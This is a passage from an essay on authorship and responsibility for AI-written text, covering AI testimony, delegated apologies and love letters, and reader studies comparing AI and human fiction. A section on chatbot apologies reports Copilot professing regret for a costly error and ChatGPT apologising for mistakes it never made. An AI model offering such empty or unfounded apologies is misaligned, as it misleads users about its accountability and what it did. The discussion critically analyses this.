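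Investigating a claim is also different from taking responsibility for it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. The model had done the mathematics, but OpenAI had to withdraw the papers, and any damage to reputation fell on the company.

### A proof and a memoir

A computer-checked proof is close to the commenter's Collatz number. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem concerns linear operators, which generalise the matrices of school algebra. On a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every matrix maps at least one direction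 into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in a separable Hilbert space, a standard kind of space with infinitely many dimensions. They wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator there maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The paper builds an operator that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

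Knowing that Claude wrote the paper gives a reader almost no further reason to believe or doubt the result, because the checkers would have accepted the same steps from a famous mathematician. But a proof checker confirms only that the steps establish the formal statement. A person is still responsible for making sure that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. That is a small job compared with the proof, but a mistake in it would mean that the proof answers a different question.

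A veteran's memoir is at the other extreme. Suppose it says, "The sergeant shot him after he had put his hands up." Readers can't repeat the event to check the claim. The sentence is evidence because the veteran saw the shooting, remembered it, and wrote it down. An LLM could produce the same sentence from thousands of other war stories. That sentence might be true of some sergeant, but it would not be evidence about this one.

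Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies a similar test to what LLMs write about themselves. Such a statement counts as evidence only if it refers to the thing it seems to describe and that thing helped cause it. When asked for a diary from their own point of view, LLMs often describe a human life. The diary may be fluent and plausible, but details such as breakfasts and bus journeys come from other people's writing.

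Readers can partly test a war memoir by comparing it with unit records and other soldiers' memories, and by questioning its author. They can't do that if there is no veteran. The case is harder when a real veteran dictates his memories and has an LLM tidy them up. The shooting is still his testimony. But if the LLM adds rain and a burning truck to make the scene vivid, readers will take those for memories too, and a historian may later use the rain to work out the date. The veteran can prevent this only by checking the text and striking out whatever he doesn't remember.

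The line about the nurse in Anna's letter belongs near the memoir. Ruth wasn't there, so the line is worth believing only if it came from someone who was.

### Can a machine testify?

In the cases so far, a machine supplied the words and a person or a company answered for them. When someone asks a chatbot a question directly, no one else relays the answer. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three common reasons for denying that a chatbot can testify: it has no intentions, nobody can judge it as a rational and responsible agent, and people can rely on it but can't trust it in a way that could be betrayed. Freiman accepts all three, but points out that people still form beliefs from what chatbots tell them. He proposes a separate category, *AI-testimony*, for these cases.

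On his definition, a person gains knowledge that p by AI-testimony if p is true, an AI system generated output that states or implies p and an algorithm delivered it without another human directly involved, and the person experiences it much as they would a human's testimony. This excludes a recorded announcement at a railway station, because no AI composed it, and a phone reading a brother's text message aloud, because that is still the brother's testimony.

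The definition is useful for sorting cases but too broad as an account of knowledge. If a chatbot invents a departure time that happens to be correct and a traveller believes it, all of Freiman's conditions hold, but the traveller is right only by luck. The definition lacks a condition about reliability. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the ways we judge more familiar sources don't carry over easily to chatbots. DuVall concludes that an LLM can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible testifier of the ordinary kind, so nobody should believe it merely on its word.

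Freiman spreads responsibility for AI-testimony across the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves others to work out the shares. This seems adequate for a faulty product, but it fits badly when a chatbot tells someone that a pharmacy that closes at six is open until eight, because no engineer said anything about the pharmacy. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as speaking on someone else's behalf doesn't solve this problem, so either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

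According to *AI assertion*, a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. An LLM that has been trained on text but not yet fine-tuned doesn't meet the first requirement. It is less clear what would count as a sanction. Users can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs down or stop using it, and a developer can retrain it, but people who make false claims also lose standing with those they misled, and they generally mind losing it.

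*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) offers a more modest description, that an LLM inherits the products of human testimony but not a testifier's standing. That seems the safest view of current chatbots. Their answers can be good evidence, sometimes better than a person's, but a reader who relies on one should treat it only as evidence and take responsibility for defending the conclusion.

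### Making the words one's own

People can also *endorse* words that someone or something else produced, which means adopting them and answering for them as their own. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of the language that LLMs use about obligation, is an example. Claude helped write and debug the analysis code, produce figures and draft the manuscript. The paper states that its authors made and verified all the analytic decisions, regenerated every headline statistic and checked it against the output, and accepted no citation or finding from an AI tool without verifying it independently. They take full responsibility for the content.

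They could do this because they understood the claims, had checked them, and could answer questions about them. Ian can't endorse the router instructions, however accurately he repeats them, because he doesn't know what they mean. Stapel's co-authors presumably understood their joint papers well, but they hadn't checked the data. An author also has to stay available to defend or correct the text, which an anonymous poster may not do.

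Taking responsibility for a text requires more than a general feeling that it is sound, because readers rely on particular claims. Suppose an LLM's report makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If exactly one is wrong, someone who checks five at random has a one in eight chance of finding it. They can honestly say they checked five claims, but they can't yet answer for the other 35.

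People can also take responsibility for only part of what they post. A reader of TsviBT's essay gave the example of someone who posts a summary with a note saying that an LLM wrote it and that, after a close reading, they think it did a great job. The note is clearly the poster's own testimony. If the summary misrepresents the document, readers know whom to blame and for what.

Checking at this level takes time, and checking a short text may take longer than writing one. TsviBT would add that checking still doesn't show readers how the endorser thinks. That is true, but readers of a statistical report mostly need correct numbers and someone to contact about errors.

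If an LLM had put the line about the nurse into Anna's letter, Anna would have to ring the ward before she could take responsibility for it, and cross it out if nobody there remembered the night. It wouldn't be enough for her to find the line kind or likely.

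## Why should an apology or a love letter come from the person who signs it?

Anna could answer for the line about the nurse once she had rung the ward. An apology is harder to take over from someone else, because most of it isn't information that she could check. Suppose Anna had promised to sit with Daniel one Tuesday so that Ruth could see her own doctor, and then forgot. She asks an LLM for help and it produces this:

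> I said I would sit with Daniel on Tuesday, and I forgot. You missed your appointment because of me. I'm sorry, and I won't let you down like that again.

Anna and Ruth both already know that the first two sentences are true. Ruth is waiting for Anna to do something, not to inform her. "I apologise" was one of J. L. Austin's main examples of a *performative*, an utterance that, like an umpire's call, does something when the right person says it in the right circumstances.

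### What an apology does

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) sets out the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies. Most of them belong to one of three tasks. The first is to admit the wrong, which means getting the facts right, accepting the blame, and not hiding a large harm behind a smaller one. The second is to feel remorse and express it. The third is to take on a duty to make amends and not repeat the wrong, which Smith expects people to show by resisting temptation for the rest of their lives. He means the list as an ideal, so an ordinary apology can fall short of it and still count.

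Other people can help with all three tasks. A friend could remind Anna which appointment Ruth missed, or warn her that saying "I'm sorry you were upset" isn't admitting fault. But only Anna can accept the blame, because she made the promise. Nobody else can be sorry on her behalf or keep her word next Tuesday.

It is less clear whether someone apologizing can delegate the wording. Anyone can type the apology for them, but its wording determines what they admit. They accept blame for a particular harm if they sign "You missed your appointment because of me," but not if they sign "I know Tuesday was difficult."

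### Resentment, claims and forgiveness

The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in a 1962 lecture that people care a great deal about the attitudes others' actions show towards them. A man who treads on a woman's hand by accident may hurt her as much as one who does it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt much more. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, and thought people have them as participants in a relationship. He contrasted them with the *objective attitude*, in which one person sees another as someone to manage, treat or cure. On his account, a person who asks for forgiveness admits that the attitude they showed deserved resentment, and gives up that attitude for the future.

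Ruth wants to know how Anna regards her now, and an LLM's draft might describe that correctly. But if Anna had asked the LLM what would calm Ruth down, she would have begun to treat Ruth as a problem to manage. Ruth could resent that as well as the missed Tuesday. She could just as easily resent it if Anna had asked a friend.

Stephen Darwall's 2006 book on the "second-person standpoint" explains why the apology has to come from Anna. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she could point out that her pain is bad, which gives everyone nearby some reason to help. Or she could demand that he get off. The demand gives him a different kind of reason, which depends on her authority to make it and on the fact that she addresses it to him. Ruth has this second kind of claim against Anna. A neighbour could drive Ruth to a new appointment, but he couldn't answer her claim, because she has no complaint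 against him.

The Arizona Court of Appeals considered a case about forgiveness, the usual reply to an apology. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage incident in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him forgave Horcasitas in words his sister had imagined. The judge, Todd Lang, said "I love that AI" and that the forgiveness felt genuine, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*. He sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. Brown's (2026) *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* reports that the appeals court vacated the sentence on 30 September 2026. The appeals court accepted the real footage in the video but objected that the rest presented the sister's words as coming directly from the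 victim. Telling the sentencing judge that the likeness was artificial hadn't solved this problem.

The appeals court was concerned with reliable evidence and a fair sentence, but Darwall's account points to the same fault. Pelkey's sister could have forgiven Horcasitas for what he did to her, or said she believed her brother would have forgiven him, but she had no authority to forgive him in her brother's name.

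None of this yet shows that Anna has to write her own apology. A debtor can answer a creditor's claim by signing a letter that a solicitor drafted.

### Battisti's argument

The philosopher Battisti (2025), in *Second‑Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, argues that some messages have to be the sender's own work. In his example, Jamie quarrels with their partner, Kia, then pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews its replies and sends them to her. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, they match what Jamie wants to say, and they end the quarrel. Jamie seems to have endorsed these messages as fully as anyone can, so if Jamie still wronged Kia, endorsement isn't enough.

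Battisti finds three simpler explanations of the wrong incomplete. Secrecy doesn't fully explain it, since Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had told her about ChatGPT's part. Lack of effort doesn't either, since some people settle quarrels with hardly any effort and nobody blames them. Nor does Jamie's apparent lack of commitment, since an insecure person might turn to ChatGPT precisely because the relationship matters so much.

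Battisti's own explanation starts from two kinds of duty between partners. A man who is bad at mowing the lawn can pay a gardener, and his partner will probably be glad. But suppose her sister dies and he pays a psychologist to console her because he is bad at comforting people. He has failed her, however good the psychologist is, because she wanted him to do it. Battisti calls the first kind of duty *outcome-based* and the second *authenticity-based*, and he puts apologising in the second group.

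*Second-person authenticity* is the standard by which one partner judges whether the other has met such a duty. It has two conditions:

- The person performs the action themselves, including the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about.
- The action fits the person's *practical identity*, meaning the patterns of thinking, behaving and reacting that they have shown their partner.

Jamie fails the second condition because the messages are beyond anything Kia has known Jamie to write. Jamie could try to fix this by uploading all their past conversations so that ChatGPT could imitate Jamie's style. The messages might then sound right, but Jamie would still fail the first condition because Jamie wouldn't have worked out what to say or how to say it.

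The second condition is weaker than the first. If Jamie had always muttered "sorry, all right?" and one day wrote a careful apology unaided, Kia would presumably be pleased. Battisti allows for this sort of change. In another of his examples, Anthony takes acting classes to become less shy, and his partner still recognises him because she can see how and why he changed. But once the second condition allows for change, it rules out little that the first doesn't.

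The first condition depends on how much thinking and feeling an apology requires. If Jamie only has to see the wrong, regret it and decide to say so, Jamie may have done everything necessary before opening ChatGPT. Battisti thinks Jamie also has to choose the ideas and the structure. He accepts that partners' duties depend on what they can reasonably expect of each other, so a couple might not wrong each other by drafting difficult messages with ChatGPT if they had agreed to do so, though few couples have.

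### Lavazza's reply and Battisti's answer

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, shares some of these worries but thinks a chatbot can help partners treat each other better if they use it reflectively. In his version of the example, Jamie keeps adjusting the prompt and editing the result until the message seems right, so Jamie and ChatGPT are co-authors.

He has two arguments, as Battisti summarises them. First, Jamie may realise that they lack the words for this situation and find some with ChatGPT's help. Second, Immanuel Kant held that an action has moral worth when someone does it because duty requires it, whether or not it comes naturally, so Jamie deserves credit if they see that they owe Kia an apology and get help to do it well.

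In *Co‑authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second‑Person Authenticity* (2025), Battisti concedes that if Jamie is open about using ChatGPT, using it can express commitment to Kia and a willingness to learn. But he doubts that a co-written message can meet the standard of second-person authenticity, because Kia can't tell which parts came from Jamie or whether the relationship would hold up without the help.

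He is more sceptical of the argument from Kant. Being authentic doesn't mean following one's inclinations, so an arrogant man who never says sorry still owes his partner an apology, and has to struggle through it himself. Kant also held that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. Battisti argues that if Jamie can manage only a clumsy apology alone, Jamie owes Kia that apology and has no duty to send a better one. This argument works only if what Jamie can do with ChatGPT doesn't count as something Jamie can do, which is part of what Battisti and Lavazza disagree about.

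Lavazza and Battisti both think that Jamie may still owe Kia something if Jamie learns nothing from co-writing the message. But Lavazza thinks the message can already be a good apology when Kia reads it, while Battisti thinks it can at most give her a reason to wait before judging and see whether Jamie learns to apologise unaided.

Jamie could deal with one of Battisti's objections by showing Kia the whole conversation with ChatGPT. She could then see which suggestions Jamie had rejected, and might learn more than she would from a finished letter. Battisti's other objection, that the relationship may not hold up without help, would also apply to couples who rely on a therapist, and few people would say they haven't really made up. So Lavazza seems right that co-writing can be part of a real apology, at least when Kia can see how Jamie did it, which she couldn't from Jamie's original messages.

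### Is the fault outsourcing?

Battisti's conditions don't mention AI, and he thinks a friend who tells Jamie exactly what to write raises the same problem. Weirich, who took the same view of the Vanderbilt email, calls the fault *emotional outsourcing*, avoiding an emotional task by giving it to someone or something else. She thinks such messages achieve their purpose partly through the act of writing them. Working out how to thank someone is already a way of appreciating them, so part of the thanks is missing if another person writes the note.

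Her example of a mother who writes her teenager's apology supports this. If the apology is for a teacher, the teacher can complain that the boy hasn't faced what he did, just as if he had used ChatGPT. Even if his mother felt sorry as she wrote, that wouldn't help, because she had done nothing wrong. AI is likely to make this more common, though. A mother can refuse, and a friend can tell Jamie to go and talk to Kia, but Battisti points out that an AI is always available and unlikely to object.

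The love letter that a man reuses for his next partner is harder to explain as outsourcing. Weirich says the man has outsourced the work to his earlier self, but this is a loose use of the word, since nobody else did the work for him. He also meets both of Battisti's conditions, if they are taken literally, because he wrote the letter and it sounds like him. Battisti could reply that the thoughts and feelings behind a message have to come from the relationship with the recipient, as he says of Jamie's apology. That would be a further requirement about whom the writer had in mind.

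Suppose the man finds the old letter, spends an evening asking which sentences are true of his new partner, crosses out the half that aren't and sends her the rest. She might still wince if she found out, but she would have less to complain about. Traditional wedding vows are second-hand too, but the couple mean them for each other and, as with a greeting card, nobody is misled about who wrote them. But the reader of a love letter usually assumes that the writer found the words while thinking of her, and with the reused letter she would be wrong.

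### The hidden third party

To see how couples use AI in their messages, Wang and Luppi selected 131 public items from 2023 to 2026 for *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026): 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and articles. In 62 items, people described using AI themselves, and in 26 they described receiving messages written with it. The rest were commentary, journalism, advice, satire and advertising. The collection can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they acknowledge that this probably turned up too many secret and disputed cases.

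Wang and Luppi call the arrangement they found most troubling a *covert triad*. Kia thinks she is talking only to Jamie, but Jamie is talking to both Kia and ChatGPT. The idea comes from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that a third person changes a relationship between two people because people can then mediate, take sides and keep secrets. Wang and Luppi count an AI as a third party when it interprets the partner's messages and suggests what to say and why, but not when it only checks spelling.

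One woman discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. Other people asked AI to explain a partner's text, sharing the partner's words without permission. Another couple, who kept arguing about chores, used ChatGPT openly, turning on its voice mode and having it "translate" each of them to the other. The woman in that couple found it helpful because "neither of us had to be the bad guy".

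### Authentic feeling and authentic phrasing

Many users defended themselves by separating what they felt from how they put it. "The feelings are mine," one wrote, in a Reddit post that Wang and Luppi lightly paraphrased, like the others, to protect the writer. On this view, a message is authentic if the sender means it, whoever found the words. Others thought that an apology isn't really yours if you need AI to write it. The researchers call the inner work of having the emotion *feeling labor*, and the work of putting it into words that a partner can take in *articulation labor*. Someone else can do only the articulation labor for you.

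People who were told that a partner had used AI objected far more often than they approved, though the search terms may have exaggerated this. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided that it showed he cared. Recipients' reactions seem to have depended on whether they saw the help as a sign of care or as delegating something the sender should have said personally.

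The users' distinction is useful, but feelings and words aren't always so separate. One user didn't know whether they were angry or just hurt until they started typing to ChatGPT and got a question back. Writing an apology can lead to a similar discovery. Suppose Jamie feels terrible about the quarrel and assumes the shouting was the problem. While trying to write, Jamie might realise that Kia was hurt by an earlier joke about her in front of her parents. If ChatGPT writes a graceful paragraph about the shouting, Jamie can approve it and mean every word without ever thinking of the joke.

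This is a better reason than Battisti's for counting the search for words as part of apologising. It allows some help, since a good question from ChatGPT might also lead Jamie to the joke. Battisti accepts this kind of use, in which an AI helps people understand their feelings before they speak.

In February 2026, Judge Tom Gilbert in Christchurch, New Zealand, questioned whether a woman who had burned down her rental home was truly sorry. The fire caused more than $500,000 of damage, according to LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT*, and her lawyer had produced letters of apology to the judge and the victims. ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI* reports that Gilbert asked two AI tools to draft a letter "expressing remorse for my offending" and concluded that AI had written hers. She may still have been sorry, since a remorseful person can use the same prompt as anyone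 else. But Gilbert's prompt didn't mention a fire or a victim. If it produced letters much like hers, hers can't have admitted much about what she had done to these particular people.

### Hard cases

People writing in a second language, like the employee who wrote an apology in Polish, have the clearest reason for wanting help. Battisti accepts translation for couples who don't share a first language, and he used ChatGPT for language support on both of his own papers. But a translator sometimes has to choose what an apology admits. "I'm sorry" in English can express sympathy or accept blame. In Spanish, *lo siento* usually works for either, but *te pido perdón* clearly asks for forgiveness. Someone who has done wrong should check which meaning the software's translation conveys.

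Shy and inarticulate people are a harder case, because some of them would say nothing if they couldn't send an AI's letter. Wang and Luppi cite the philosopher Ellie Anderson's point that boys and men often learn not to put their feelings into words. Battisti's principle about ability awkwardly implies that a man who can't manage even a clumsy apology alone has no duty to apologise today, which leaves his partner with nothing. She would surely prefer an honest message that he wrote with help. He could tell ChatGPT what he did, have it ask him questions, and send her his own answers. If even that is too much, he could send ChatGPT's draft and say that he needed help to write it.

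Weirich adds that it is unfair to expect everyone to hide the social scripts they rely on. Some neurodivergent people find explicit scripts easier, and nearly everyone uses some formula when writing to the bereaved.

She also asks whether it might be a mercy to let an LLM write the first draft of a sympathy letter when writing it would stir up the sender's own grief. Facing what one did is part of apologising, even when it hurts, but Ruth gains nothing if Anna suffers while writing her condolences. If Anna had buried her own brother the year before, she could reasonably let an LLM help. She could also just write, "I can't write about this yet, but I'm thinking of you," and Ruth would learn something true that she wouldn't learn from four polished paragraphs.

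### When the chatbot says sorry for itself

In all these cases a person was responsible for the apology, but chatbots also apologise for their own mistakes. In one of Magnus and colleagues' examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that its wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that the user's trust was important to it, and that it wanted to help make things right.

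Magnus and colleagues compare a chatbot's apology to a bank's recorded apology for keeping callers on hold, only with better wording. They argue that a chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because people have often written it, and that it has no regret or beliefs about itself to express. It also can't have the relationship with the user that an apology requires, in which each side recognises the other as responsible and the offender decides to change. Chatbots will even apologise when they have done nothing wrong. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT apologising, in a new conversation, for having recommended that the user hire a giraffe.

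One reply is that users can treat a chatbot's messages as apologies without believing that they are. People already do something similar when they treat a chatbot's sentence about opening hours as if someone had told them, and learn when the shop opens. Magnus and colleagues answer that pretending a chatbot is sorry teaches the user nothing about the world. They allow one exception, which is that a chatbot's apologies would give the user useful information if it apologised more for serious errors and refused to apologise when it had made none.

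A stronger reply is that an apology may not need feelings at all. Bovens (2021), in *Reconciliation*, notes that people welcome apologies from institutions for questionable policies. A ministry feels no remorse, but its apology can still matter because the ministry can admit the wrong, pay compensation and change its rules. A chatbot that kept a record of its mistakes and reliably avoided repeating them could do some of this. Magnus and colleagues based their case partly on chatbots' inability to plan and on how little many of them remembered between conversations. Those points are weaker now that AI agents can pursue a goal for days. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), in *AI Apology*, go further, suggesting that an AI with moral autonomy could in theory apologise much as people do.

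This reply shows that a chatbot's apology could one day be worth more than a recording. But an institution has money, and officials whom people can question and dismiss. Copilot offered to look into the topic again and provide correct information, which might prevent another loss, but it had no money of its own to repay the $130. Microsoft could refund it, and a short note from the company with the refund would better serve the purpose of an apology.

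## Is the preference for a human author a prejudice?

Unlike Jamie, who owes Kia an apology, a novelist owes most readers nothing of the kind. A reader who enjoys a short story and then thinks less of it because an AI wrote it can't say that anyone let him down. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) describes the idea that a story is worth more because of the life and hard work behind it as an "aesthetic prejudice" that people rarely recognise in themselves.

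Readers have been prejudiced about authors before. Charlotte Brontë published *Jane Eyre* in 1847 under the name Currer Bell, and reviewers argued about whether Bell was a man. Two years later she complained that a critic in The Economist had called the book praiseworthy if a man wrote it and "odious" if a woman did.

### The case for the text alone

W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in their 1946 essay "The Intentional Fallacy" that critics shouldn't judge a poem by what the poet intended. If the poet succeeded, the poem itself shows the intention, and if not, a diary explaining the plan doesn't make the poem any better. They compared a poem to a pudding, which we judge by whether it works. They also discussed T. S. Eliot's line about mermaids singing, which might allude to John Donne. They thought critics should decide whether it does by studying the poems, and that Eliot's own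 answer wouldn't settle the question.

If "The Intentional Fallacy" is right, an AI's lack of intentions is no reason to mark down its poem. But the paper is about literature, and it makes an explicit exception for practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly works out what the writer meant. Anna's message to Ruth, "I'm here whenever you want company," is a practical message. If Anna only meant to be polite and Ruth takes it as a sincere offer, Ruth has misread it.

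Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author" (1967). He described a text as a weave of quotations from countless places in the culture, and said that they come together in the reader. That could also describe an LLM's output, but Barthes was objecting to the habit of explaining a book by its author's life and treating that explanation as its final meaning. He didn't think that setting the author aside leaves a text with a single correct reading, so his essay gives little support to the idea that a fair reader must always give the same words the same score.

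Logicians have a related rule against the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the dream is no reason to reject the structure. Origins still matter when nobody can check the claim, as with the veteran's memory of the shooting.

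A defender of the text-only view can fairly argue that someone who thinks less of a story after learning who wrote it should be able to point to a fault they missed on first reading. If they can't, they seem to be doing what Brontë's critic did.

### A second *Quixote* and a false Vermeer

Jorge Luis Borges published the most famous reply in 1939, as a joke. In his story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*", a French writer of the early twentieth century tries to write parts of *Don Quixote* again, arriving at Cervantes's exact words by himself rather than copying them. He manages two chapters and part of a third. The narrator then compares a sentence that calls history the mother of truth. He reads it as conventional praise of history when Cervantes writes it, but as the startling idea that history makes things true when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William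 James. The narrator also finds Menard's Spanish old-fashioned and affected, though the same words were ordinary Spanish in Cervantes's day.

The narrator of Borges's "Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote" is a pompous admirer of Menard, and Borges was partly making fun of critics. But being old-fashioned is a real feature of style, and readers can't recognize it without knowing when the text was written. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin argued instead that Menard had only produced another copy of Cervantes's text, and that readers can interpret one work in several ways.

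Whichever side is right about Menard, readers interpret words differently when they believe someone else wrote them. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people read the same metaphors, attributed either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. Readers found the metaphors more meaningful, understood them faster and drew more from them when they were attributed to the poet. Such readers may honestly report getting less from an AI's story, because they looked for less in it. But this doesn't make the human version better. Borges's narrator thinks Menard's *Quixote* is richer than Cervantes's.

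Philosophers have argued over a similar problem in painting. In 1937 Han van Meegeren sold his own painting, *The Supper at Emmaus*, as a lost Vermeer, and the leading expert Abraham Bredius called it Vermeer's masterpiece. After van Meegeren confessed in 1945, people stopped admiring the painting, although it hadn't changed.

Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that Van Meegeren's fake Vermeer was as beautiful as ever and that thinking otherwise was snobbery. It lacked originality, because Vermeer had found a new way to paint in the seventeenth century and Van Meegeren was imitating it almost three hundred years later. Lessing thought this mattered a great deal to the history of art but wasn't an aesthetic fault.

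Goodman disagreed in 1968. He argued that even if a viewer can't tell an original from a copy today, knowing that they differ gives the viewer a reason to look for differences and a chance to learn to see them. Once experts knew which "Vermeers" were Van Meegeren's, they could compare them with the real ones, and the fakes became much easier to spot. Goodman didn't extend this to single texts, because any accurate copy of a poem is the poem. Two identical letters have no hidden difference for Ruth to discover. But his point could still apply to human and AI writing compared as two large groups.

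Denis Dutton's reply, from 1979, applies to texts more directly. He thought that every work of art is also a performance, in which someone achieves something with the means they have. A listener who admires a pianist's speed will feel differently on learning that an engineer sped up the recording, even though it sounds the same. A reader can likewise admire a novelist for keeping track of forty characters over four years of writing in the evenings. An LLM's novel might be an achievement too, but a different one, and partly the achievement of the engineers who built the model.

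Lessing and Dutton disagree about whether achievement is part of a work's aesthetic value, but both think the achievement is real and worth caring about. So someone who prefers human novels because they admire the achievement isn't making a mistake. But if they learn that a human didn't write a novel and then decide its plot is slower than they had thought, that judgment is a mistake.

### Blind tests of stories and poems

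Perhaps people prefer human authors simply because they expect them to write better. *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested this. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) was an early report on the research. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults in the United States each read one story of about 1,000 words, according to Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*. Three of the six stories had appeared in literary magazines or collections, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. Sears and Weisberg told some readers the truth about the author and others the opposite.

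Readers rated how absorbing their story was on a scale from −3 to 3. ChatGPT's stories averaged 1.42 and the human ones 1.00. Stories labelled as human-written averaged 1.32 and those labelled as AI-written 1.10. The words therefore made a difference of 0.42 points and the label 0.22. In the experiments on comfort, too, the wording usually mattered more than the label. Il Foglio reports that readers also rated the quality of ChatGPT's stories 6% higher. ChatGPT's stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

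The study had many readers but only three stories on each side, so one dull human story could account for much of the gap, and another thousand readers wouldn't fix that. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because the researchers gave both labels to the same stories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* adds that people with a better opinion of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI-written. This looks like prejudice both for and against AI, since a general opinion of AI is poor evidence about a story one has just read.

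In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which one a human wrote. They were right 52% of the time in one experiment and 39% in the other. Random guessing would give 50%, and with over 400 people in each experiment, 39% is too low to be chance. The readers who scored 39% had noticed a real difference between the stories but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

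Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had found the same thing with poems in 2024, using a much weaker model, ChatGPT 3.5. They asked 1,634 people to tell its poems from those of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, and people were right 46.6% of the time. Another 696 people rated the poems and generally preferred the AI's, but they gave lower ratings to poems they thought an AI had written. Porter and Machery suggest that people without much experience of poetry like the AI's poems because they are easier to understand, and that these readers expect AI poems to be bad, so they conclude that a person wrote the ones they like. The same reasoning could explain the 39%. If 61% of readers preferred ChatGPT's story, and everyone took their favourite to be the human one, 39% would be right.

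*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the blind judgments of 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, the trained readers showed a six- to eightfold preference for the human writers, while the general readers thought the AI wrote better. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, which suggests that they were responding to something in the prose. But the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns authors voice even experts prefer it* reports that even they chose the AI's text once the researchers had trained the model on a particular author's work, which cost about $81 on average.

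Not every test has favoured AI. Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 380 people each read one of 200 stories, written by ChatGPT or by students. The stories were equally entertaining, but ChatGPT's stories drew readers in less, apparently because they used fewer personal pronouns. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence informally tested eight stories of about 350 words in August 2025, half of them by AI and half by established authors, including Robin Hobb and himself. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters rated the AI stories higher on average and as a group identified the origin of only three. Lawrence (2025) thought humans would clearly win with novellas of 20,000 words, but AI has improved a great deal since then, so that may no longer be true.

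These tests make it hard to defend a preference for human authors by claiming that they write better short fiction. But experiments on labels suggest that such evidence may not change many minds. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes research in which people judged creative writing more harshly when they thought it came from AI. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* adds that this held even when AI had written only part of the text, and that the researchers had little success reducing the bias. By contrast, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect. Its averages were 4.72 for stories with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. But it had only about 250 readers, too few to rule out an effect as small as the one in *Bot or not*.

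The bias can also hurt human writers. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals, or had books withdrawn from sale, after people accused them of using AI. If readers can't distinguish AI writing from human writing better than chance, a reader's suspicion is very weak evidence that an author used AI.

### One writer against a crowd

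Mark Thornton compared LLMs' comforting replies with the averaged guesses at a livestock fair, an idea he develops in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. Averaging works because people's mistakes partly cancel out. If 100 people each misjudge a cow's weight by about 50 pounds, some too high and some too low, their average will typically be off by only about 5 pounds. If an LLM's reply is this sort of average, each human writer in these experiments was competing with something like the combined work of many people. Thornton thinks that seeing it this way makes the LLM's success more ordinary and less humbling.

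In Il Foglio, the psychologist Cameron Jones similarly says of fiction that the models learn to be an average, inoffensive person who appeals to nearly everyone. That would help explain why general readers like their stories and trained readers often don't.

But the cow had a true weight, and there is no single right letter for Ruth. Averaging also keeps any mistake that most people make. It can remove the details that make a letter fit one person, such as a memory of a brother singing in the kitchen, which few people who have lost a brother share.

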